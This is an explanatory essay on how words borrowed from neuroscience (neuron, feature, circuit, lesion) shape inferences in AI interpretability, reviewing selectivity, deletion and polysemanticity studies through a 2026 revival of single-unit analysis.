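# Neuroscience vocabulary in AI interpretability and the inferences it supports

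## Which words did interpretability take from neuroscience?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how an artificial neural network arrives at its output, usually by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs. They describe those numbers in words that neuroscientists use for brains, such as neurons, features and circuits, and they compare removing a component to a lesion. The best-known operation in a modern language model is called attention. Some of these words date from the first mathematical models of nerve cells in the 1940s, and others came later, when researchers began to copy experiments from the study of vision.

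Words borrowed from neuroscience create expectations about the networks they describe. Someone who hears that a network has a neuron for dogs may expect that this neuron does nothing else, and that the network would stop recognising dogs without it. Both are factual claims about software that could be false whatever is true of brains, so judging them requires some knowledge of what the software does.

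### How an artificial network computes

The smallest part of a network is the unit, which most papers call a neuron. A unit is a number. To obtain it, the computer multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

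a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3, so the unit's value is 0.3. If the inputs are 2 and 2, the sum is −0.7, and the value is 0 because the unit replaces negative sums with 0. The unit's value on a given input is called its activation. This calculation is all the unit does, whereas a biological neuron also involves chemistry and fires trains of impulses over time.

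Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weight is on one axis. The distinction matters because a network may well represent a property of its input (a feature, in one use of that word) along a direction that doesn't line up with any single unit.

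Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how a language model gets its weights without anyone choosing them. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has billions or trillions of weights set this way.

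Modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a learned vector. A series of blocks, each with two layers, then revises these vectors. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward layer, made of units much like the one above, works on each position separately. A final layer converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

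Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. If x is the vector at some position, then (leaving out a rescaling step) the block computes:

x → x + output of the attention layer

x → x + output of the feed-forward layer

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Almost everything in the model communicates through this shared sum, so a layer near the end can use something that a layer near the beginning added, without a direct connection between them. Picturing a transformer as cells connected by fibres leaves out this shared channel.

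Researchers can inspect every part of a language model. Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the resulting numbers still don't amount to an explanation. Keller and Eisenmann locate the gap using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Engineers know a language model's hardware thoroughly, as well as its training objective and the sequence of matrix multiplications it performs. But that sequence is the same for every set of weights, good or useless, so it does not reveal what procedure a trained model follows when it adds two numbers or works out whom a pronoun refers to. Interpretability researchers are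 mostly trying to find that procedure.

### From nerve cells to units, and back to the laboratory

The weighted sum began as a theory of the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modeled the neuron using five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only delay that matters is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, a neuron's firing behaves like a proposition that is true or false at each moment, so logic can describe any network of such neurons.

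They tried the idea on a small illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for an instant produces a feeling of heat, while one held there longer produces only cold. In their solution, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and had stopped by the next step. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps. They drew a net that does this, and then remarked that quite different nets, under other assumptions about the receptors, would produce the same illusion. The general result is stronger: for any behaviour of this kind there are indefinitely many nets, differently wired, that produce it. So the behaviour of a system, however completely one records it, does not single out the mechanism. (Access to the inside helps a great deal here, though it does not make the problem vanish,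 since several descriptions of one mechanism can also fit the same recordings.)

McCulloch and Pitts, whose paper introduced the neuron model that AI adopted, cautioned against mistaking the model for the cell. They showed that a net that learns has an equivalent with fixed wiring, but wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought real learning was a lasting change in nervous tissue.

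*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) made the connections adjustable. The perceptron was "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine", in which sensory points send excitatory and inhibitory impulses to a layer of association units. A unit fires if the sum of its impulses reaches a threshold, and learning raises or lowers the strength of the signal that the unit passes on. Rosenblatt deliberately left out the details of particular organisms, many of which were unknown at the time, but he intended the perceptron as a theory of how brains store information. Engineers later kept the name and the weighted sum, replaced the all-or-none threshold with graded functions such as ReLU, and mostly stopped making claims about brains.

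The methods have a different origin. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in a cat's visual system, hoping to learn what each stage of the pathway contributes by comparing which patterns of light excite its cells. At first, the cells in the cortex did not respond to spots of light. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the breakthrough came in 1958, when a cell fired "like a machine gun" as the two slid a black dot into their instrument. They then projected bars of light at different angles and found that most cells in this area have a preferred orientation. These cells also have a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene where a stimulus affects the cell. According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, the receptive fields of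 the cells Hubel and Wiesel named simple have excitatory and inhibitory regions whose effects add up roughly linearly. This is close to a weighted sum, so an artificial unit is a fair first approximation of these cells. In the cells they named complex, the effects do not add up this way.

Both lines meet in Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay from the company OpenAI that gave much of today's interpretability its programme. Most earlier work had looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed "an approach inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", with thousands of hours spent on individual units and even individual weights. They put forward three claims, based mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs:

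- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can rigorously study and understand both.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

"Zoom In" modelled its three claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong, and the paper used the parallel to admit that some of its own claims might fail. For its third claim, universality, it offered only what it called anecdotal evidence: detectors for curves and for one other simple pattern had turned up in several vision networks. It added that if every network had its own unrelated internal structure, researchers would have to start afresh with each model and would do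 best to study a few important ones.

### The words and what they suggest

The table lists the seven main terms. Its last column gives the conclusion that a reader with the neuroscience in mind will tend to draw, whether or not any researcher has asserted it.

| Word | Meaning in neuroscience | Meaning in interpretability | Conclusion the word invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A living cell that combines signals from other cells and fires electrical impulses | A unit: one number, computed from a weighted sum of inputs | The unit is the natural part to study, and each one has its own job |
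| Feature | A property of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, to which a cell responds selectively | A property of the input that the network tracks, or the direction that tracks it | The network's activity divides into parts that people can name |
| Attention | The prioritising of signals that matter for current behaviour | A weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text, with weights computed from the vectors | The model concentrates on the words with large weights, and they explain its answer |
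| Circuit | Connected pathways that underlie a function such as vision or movement | A subgraph: features or components and the connections between them | Each task has one definite mechanism, separable from the rest |
| Lesion | Damage to tissue, whose effect on behaviour reveals something about the tissue's role | Ablation: the replacement of an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input | Whatever ability disappears was the job of the missing part |
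| Stimulation | Artificial activation of tissue, for example with an electric current | Steering: the addition of a direction to the activations | The behaviour that follows is what the direction normally produces |
| Representation | Activity that stands for something and guides what the animal does | A layer's vector of activations, or information that a simple classifier can read from it | The model uses the information |

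AI and the sciences of brain and mind have borrowed words from each other. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, call this conceptual borrowing, in which a young science that lacks words for what it finds takes them from neighbouring fields, along with associations that may or may not suit. AI took "neuron", "synapse" and "stimulus" from the sciences of brain and mind, which took "coding", "decoding", "channel" and "circuit" from computing and information theory. Interpretability's "circuit" is therefore a word that neuroscience had itself borrowed, and its meaning has changed. McCulloch and Pitts used it for a loop around which activity could reverberate indefinitely. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as having connections only from each layer to the next, so it cannot contain such a loop.

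Neuroscientists and AI researchers have been copying each other's vocabulary for eighty years, so they would share many of these words even if brains and transformers had nothing interesting in common. The shared vocabulary is therefore weaker evidence that the two are alike than an outsider might think.

### Names, methods and hypotheses

Some terms are borrowed only as names. "Attention" is close to a pure case. Floridi and Nobre judge the similarities between the psychological process and the transformer's operation "superficial and negligible". Even if the similarities are stronger than this, the name alone supports no conclusion about the operation. Such a name does no harm as long as everyone treats it as a label.

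Interpretability also borrowed experimental methods from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues checked their interpretation of units partly by methods from visual neuroscience, such as drawing artificial stimuli and measuring how the response changes as the stimulus varies. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list such methods as one way to study the inside of AI systems, and hope that interpretability's own tools will also be used to study brains. A method can work better on a model than on a brain. A researcher can set one activation to zero, run the model, restore the value and run it again on exactly the same input, whereas a surgeon cannot restore tissue after removing it. Neuroscientists also had more experience in using these methods well, and Olah and colleagues thank them for pointing out weaknesses in the project's methods. In 2019 the vision scientist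 Brian Wandell pressed the group about its failure to use tuning curves, which plot a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, and about the importance of families of units. The published essay draws on both.

The most ambitious borrowings include a hypothesis about how the network is organised. All three claims in *Zoom In* are hypotheses of this kind. Brains and networks have different origins and are made of different parts, so only experiments on networks, not anatomy, can support these claims.

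Readers can mistake a statement that is true by definition for an empirical finding. For example, the glossary in *Zoom In* defines a feature as any "scalar function of the input", meaning any single number that depends on the input, and a circuit as any subgraph. By those definitions every network has features and circuits, including one with random weights that has never been trained on a picture. *Zoom In* also argues that the features are typically meaningful and the circuits understandable. This claim needs evidence, and the paper supplies some and defines "meaningful feature" separately. A reader who skips the glossary can easily infer from "this network has circuits" that "this network has intelligible mechanisms", which would be a discovery if true.

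### Replacing the word with its definition

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI programmers who gave parts of their programs labels such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these labels wishful mnemonics, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what has yet to be shown, and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

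Mitchell extends the complaint to "neural" and "learning", arguing that a machine that had learned in the human sense could use what it had learned in new situations, which machines often could not do. That example is now dated. Keller and Eisenmann describe models that were trained only to predict the next token but could solve a vast range of other tasks. McDermott's point still holds, because people discovered this broader ability by testing the models. Nobody could have deduced it from the word "learning" or, in 2021, ruled it out by objecting to the word.

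A variant of McDermott's remedy suits interpretability better, since most of its terms have a mathematical definition. A reader can replace a borrowed word in a claim with its definition, rather than with a blank label, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

Sometimes a word borrowed from neuroscience supports the same inference in an artificial network. When researchers say that one unit "excites" another, they mean that the weight between them is positive. If the first unit's activation rises by some amount and all else stays fixed, the second unit's input sum rises by that amount times the weight. The effect is therefore in the direction that "excites" suggests, although a ReLU keeps the second unit's output at zero while the sum is below zero.

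After the replacement, the sentence "this neuron detects dogs, so the network uses it to recognise dogs" becomes "this weighted sum, cut off at zero, was large on the pictures of dogs that the researcher tried, so the network uses it to recognise dogs". The conclusion no longer follows. The sum may be just as large on pictures that the researcher did not try; Olah and colleagues themselves found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Or the later layers may give this unit almost no weight. Each possibility can be checked by an experiment, and the test is mainly useful for identifying these experiments. It rarely proves a conclusion false, but it shows how much of the support came from measurement rather than from the word.

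A conclusion that fails the test may still be true, but it has to be established separately. This answers the objection that the test is rigged in favour of the sceptic. If we replace "heart" with a list of the positions of its atoms, nothing about pumping blood follows in any obvious way, yet hearts pump blood. Physiologists established this by watching hearts and measuring blood, and an interpretability researcher can justify saying "detects" in the same way. Higher-level descriptions can be true and useful even when nobody can derive them from lower-level ones, and Keller and Eisenmann rightly warn against dismissing machine cognition because its parts are simple. The same caution applies to Floridi and Nobre, who flatly describe AI systems as not intelligent. That view may be right, but it doesn't follow from AI having taken its vocabulary from psychology.

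The test requires a settled definition, which some of the borrowed words lack. Floridi and Nobre end with the example of horsepower, a term James Watt introduced to sell steam engines to people who owned horses. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, and nobody buying an engine expects it to work like a horse. They hope that the vocabulary of AI will one day be as harmless (whether researchers should speed this up by changing the words is a separate dispute). But Watt attached a number to horsepower from the start, whereas "feature" and "circuit" have several definitions in current use, and a conclusion may follow from one and not from another. "Neuron" is closer to horsepower because its definition is simple arithmetic that nobody disputes, so any disagreement about what single neurons do in a network has to be about the evidence.

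## Does a single artificial neuron have a meaning of its own?

The best-known argument that one nerve cell can stand for one thing comes from the physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Single units and sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about how cells produce perception. One is that researchers should study the nervous system at the level of individual cells and their interactions, rather than anything larger or smaller. Another is that perceiving a scene amounts to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. Neuroscientists call this view the neuron doctrine, a name anatomists had already given to the claim that nervous tissue consists of separate cells.

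The extreme version is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, made up the idea around 1969 in a comic story for students about a surgeon who removes all the cells that represent a patient's mother. Critics objected that a brain would need a spare cell for everything it might ever encounter, and that the death of one cell could leave a person unable to recognize a relative.

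Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) then found something that looked much like the joke. They recorded from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but barely to other faces, animals or buildings. Another responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in costume, and to her written name.

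These cells are probably not grandmother cells, for a reason that matters for networks too. The researchers could sample only a tiny fraction of the cells in the region, with about a hundred pictures per session. If exactly one cell stood for Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it, so many cells must respond to her. And a cell that responds to one picture subject in a hundred will probably respond to others that nobody thought to show. (The Aniston cell later fired at Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.)

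Artificial networks contain similar units. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported units for Lady Gaga and Spider-Man in a model that links images with text. They added that such models use combinations of units to represent the vast majority of people they recognise, rather than a separate unit for each person.

### The unit as a natural object

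The neuron doctrine, applied to artificial networks, is the claim that a unit is a natural object with one job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, split this claim into assumptions that people easily make when they see a picture of what a unit responds to: that the picture is typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, if a unit responds to white noise, software that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the unit.

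The comparison with a biological cell gives the claim little support. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large cortical pyramidal cell would respond to its inputs, and needed five to eight layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites this work for the statement that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. That number doesn't apply to neurons in general, because the study modeled only one type of cell, and a network with one hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors.

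A unit is far simpler than a cell, but this doesn't settle whether units have meanings, because even a very simple part can have a clear job. Algebra gives a stronger reason to doubt that they do.

### Why a feature need not line up with a unit

Suppose that a layer has two units and represents two features of a picture, the amount of fur f and the amount of metal m. Let fur lie along the direction (1, 1) and metal along (1, −1). The activations are then:

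(a₁, a₂) = f × (1, 1) + m × (1, −1) = (f + m, f − m)

Both units respond to both features. A researcher who looked only at the first unit would find it active for cats and for cars, and might conclude that the network had muddled them. But the layer has lost nothing, because half the sum of the two activations is f and half the difference is m. A later layer can compute either with weights of ½ and ±½. (There are as many units as features here, so this is a different matter from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.)

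Solinsky and Pakhomov give a similar example in three dimensions. A network could store "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), or as three less tidy vectors such as (0.5, −3, 2), and behave identically as long as the weights in the next step match. If everything in a network were linear, the meaning of a single unit would therefore be arbitrary.

Networks are not linear, though. Suppose we apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to each unit in the fur and metal example. A picture with f = 1 and m = 2 gives (3, −1), which becomes (3, 0). A picture with f = 0 and m = 3 gives (3, −3), which also becomes (3, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two pictures. If each feature had its own unit, the activations would have been (1, 2) and (0, 3), and ReLU would not have changed either. A function like ReLU, which acts on each unit separately,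 therefore treats the unit axes differently from all other directions, and this gives us some reason to expect training to align features with those axes.

That is only an incentive, and experiments have to establish how strong it is. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that units in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that nonlinear functions concentrate meaning in individual units "somewhat", but not enough to eliminate units with several meanings.

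The residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, lacks even this incentive because no function acts on its coordinates one at a time. One could rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation wherever a layer reads from it and the same rotation wherever a layer writes to it, and get the same output for every input, though the rescaling steps need a little care. The design therefore gives no coordinate special status. Trained models do have a few unusual coordinates. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic attributed these mainly to the training algorithm, because it adjusts each coordinate separately.

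Whether a neuron has a meaning of its own depends partly on which numbers a researcher calls neurons. In a transformer, the best candidates are the units inside the feed-forward layers, just after the nonlinear function. Each unit adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the unit's activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each unit as a vector that the context switches on.

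Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using emergency department records. They treated the 192 numbers output by each of its 12 layers as neurons. They scored how surprisingly well each number tracked each diagnostic code in a set, and defined selectivity as the share of a number's total score that fell on one code. The highest selectivity was 0.73, where a true grandmother cell would approach 1, and the best pairing of number and code was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. They rightly concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. But this is only weak evidence about the units inside the layers, because the model's design gives the least reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful in the outputs of whole layers.

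### Are selective units the important ones?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested a more specific form of the one-job claim on networks that classify photographs. If a unit responds strongly to one class of picture, does the network need that unit more than others? They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. Take the unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, and its average on all other classes, μ_rest:

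selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues (2018) deleted units from trained networks and compared each unit's selectivity with how much accuracy the network lost without it. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) report that most deletions had little effect and that selectivity hardly predicted the size of the effect. Units with ambiguous responses were as likely to be critical as clearly tuned ones. In its summary for the public, DeepMind (2018), where Morcos worked, said that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

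However, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes could completely lose its ability to recognise one class while its overall accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. Barrett and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.22 between this drop and selectivity, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between units. They interpret this as a weak link in which some highly selective units were critical for particular classes and many were unimportant. They don't explain the minus sign, but it fits their interpretation if a loss of accuracy counts as a negative number. Zhou and colleagues also found that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit responded to most strongly, and that gains on other classes could cancel the loss.

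In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance and deleting non-selective units harmed it, although networks with both kinds did best. In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues deleted the highly selective units that simple classifiers had marked as most important, and argued that the result falsified that way of finding important units.

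All these experiments share a weakness. If several units do the same job, deleting one changes little even when the job is essential. Deletion also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, since it starts from a network that has already organised itself around them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got around both problems by changing the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

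loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes the network for having selective units, and a positive α rewards it. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each setting of α. The final layer was left out because its units represent the network's possible answers and therefore have to be selective.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs, it raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on a simpler set, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked whether the selectivity in the penalised networks had just moved to other directions, as in the fur and metal example, and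 found that it had mostly gone.

That is good evidence that these networks did not need units devoted to single classes. It is much weaker evidence about whether units have meanings. A unit that responds only to fur could still score low, because many animals have fur. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge an example from Ukita (2018), who found that deleting units with a strong preference for edges at one angle hurt accuracy more than deleting units without one.

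In several studies, selective units clearly did matter. In a network that generates pictures, Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units whose activity matched particular objects. According to *What One Neuron Knows*, a news summary of that work, removing a single unit reduced the number of trees by 53.3%. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed groups of units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words in networks trained on unlabelled images, and found separate recognition deficits for the different groups. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that deleting units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than deleting less selective ones. But when others deleted a "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a product review is favourable, the effect was equivocal.

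Much of the conflict arises because studies measure different things. Selective units look unimportant when researchers delete one and measure overall accuracy, but important when they delete a group and measure the ability that matches the group's selectivity. Both results can be true of the same network, and neither justifies using selectivity as a substitute for measuring the effect of deletion. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a recent example from a language model, using learned features instead of units. Among ten features that responded to people's names, the most selective one preferred its name, Sid, by 321 to 1 but had the second-smallest effect when removed. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, though with only ten features a correlation that strong could be chance.

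Selective units may also fail to resemble the brain regions that inspired the search for them. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) used a standard brain-imaging test to find units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words in 35 networks. All the trained networks had such units, but the untrained ones did not. The study then compared the units' responses to 515 pictures with those of the corresponding brain regions in eight people. One person's average response in a region predicted another's with a median correlation of 0.71, whereas the units reached 0.56. For the finer pattern of activity within a region, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21. The face region in people, for example, responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the face units did not. Lesion tests showed that the selective units were neither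 necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses. By contrast, Prince and colleagues had reported that their selective units could predict responses in all the matching regions. In either case, calling a group of units "face-selective" establishes only that it passed the test for faces.

### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Solinsky and Pakhomov give examples from another vision network, including a unit for lipstick and wild boars and one for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a unit in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and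 colleagues (2026) still treat such units as widespread in large language models, and they built a system of several AI agents to describe them.

Barrett and colleagues point out that neuroscientists also found relatively few cells with clear tuning, like the simple cells of the visual cortex, and that cells with ambiguous tuning often carry a good deal of information about the task. The best-known case is mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order and then either recognise or recall the sequence. Many cells responded to combinations of the task and the objects. After the researchers removed each cell's simple preference for one task from the data, they could still tell from the population's activity which task the monkey was doing. The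 activity was less varied on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

Such mixing can be useful. Let s be 1 or 0 depending on which object an animal sees, and r be 1 or 0 depending on which rule applies. Suppose the animal should respond only when exactly one of them is 1. A downstream cell that fires when a weighted sum of s and r exceeds a threshold can't do this. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold while their sum did not, which is impossible because the threshold can't be negative (the cell must stay silent when s and r are both 0). But if the downstream cell also receives input from a cell that fires only when s and r are both 1, whose output is sr, it can use the sum s + r − 2sr. This sum is 1 in the two cases where the animal should respond and 0 in the others, so the downstream cell can solve the task.

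The cat and car unit is less like the extra cell in this calculation than the shared idea of "several meanings" suggests. The extra cell is useful because it responds to two things in combination, whereas the InceptionV1 unit responds to either a cat or a car. Cats and cars rarely form a meaningful combination, and researchers have mostly explained the unit's behavior as a side effect of fitting too many features into too few units. As in the prefrontal cortex, a network unit without an obvious label may still be doing important work, but Rigotti and colleagues' explanation of why the mixing happens would need its own evidence in networks.

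### The return to single units in 2026

By 2023 most interpretability researchers had given up on reading units directly. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions to read instead. In 2026 several groups argued that this had been premature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward units as with the learned directions. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model internals, added 8.6 million units from nine models in November, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

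Cammarata makes the boldest version of this claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find the original examples of polysemantic units and now thinks researchers misread them. The essay argues that InceptionV1's last layer was confusing because of faults in the network's design. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, counted the positive and negative sides of each unit separately. It classified about 90% of these sides as having one main function, about 7% as having two related functions and 2–4% as not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used an older model and weaker tools.

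Cammarata thinks most of the remaining messy units grew offshoots during training. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The unit looks polysemantic if it is examined only after training. Cammarata now has a different explanation for the cat and car unit, which is that it detects a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This is easy to test in principle, because a plain V should activate the unit, and a cat's face or a car's front without one should not.

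The 90% figure is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with whether related idioms in two languages count as the same thing. If "related" is defined loosely enough, almost any unit has one job. *Media Monitor* reports that one critic, Chris Potts of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch. Another, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

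Predictions are a better test than labels, and the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplies some. Working with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of unit activations to zero on each run and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Units therefore have most of their effect when they are strongly active, so those are the cases a description has to cover. AI agents then wrote a short description of each unit. Given only the description, a second model could tell text that activates the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text usually has nothing to do with the unit's subject. The second model's more impressive result was simulating strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from removing the unit. Tigges and colleagues accept that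 some units are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a unit and what it adds to the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Across their samples, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning, because a unit could add different concepts at different times without ever adding them together. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many units, which fits Goh and colleagues' finding that most people have no unit dedicated to them.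 In practical tests, units chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Any such result depends on the text the researcher uses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that the field set out to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a unit on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tigges and colleagues' examples include a unit for Colorado with a rare second role related to tornadoes. A smaller sample could easily have missed that role, just as a set of a hundred pictures could leave out Lisa Kudrow.

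Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, responds to this problem by making the choice of text explicit. To find the units that respond to, say, a "for" loop in the programming language Python, Wilam's software generates one set of programs with a real loop and another where the word "for" appears in some other role, such as inside a comment. A third set of ordinary programs gives each unit's usual average μ₀ and spread σ₀. Each activation x becomes

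z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

and the unit's score is its average z on the first set minus its average z on the second. A raw difference of 0.5 counts for a lot in a unit that normally varies by 0.2 (a score of 2.5) and for almost nothing in one that varies by 10 (0.05). The software then repeats everything with freshly drawn programs to measure the noise, and shuffles the labels to check that a score doesn't appear from nothing. Of 188 Python constructs, 19 failed checks of this kind. Wilam takes no side on whether units or learned features are the better thing to read, and reports an uncomfortable detail: a coarser way of measuring a unit's usual behaviour picks out different units as the ones that respond to a construct.

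Solinsky and Pakhomov, writing in the same month, think the words "neuron" and "vector" both "proved a hindrance" because they led researchers to assume that each position in a model's internal vectors means something. Cells are real objects that one can measure, and the name made artificial neurons seem like real objects too. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads meanings into single coordinates of the residual stream. It is weaker against feed-forward units, where the nonlinear function gives the positions a special status for reasons unrelated to biology, and where the 2026 experiments found more order than the field had expected. Researchers may have first believed in meaningful units for a poor reason, but the belief now looks roughly right for many units in current language models.

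## What is a feature?

Physiologists looked for feature detectors long before anyone looked for them in software. In 1959, Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, meaning that changing everything else made little difference. They found four types of fibre, most of which responded to local patterns of light and dark rather than to brightness itself. One type responded best when a small dark object entered its part of the scene, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Changing the lighting, or moving a background of grass and flowers, had no effect. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reprints the passage in which they say they were tempted to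 call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name fits how frogs feed, since a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, as Heeger quotes them in *Perception Lecture Notes*.

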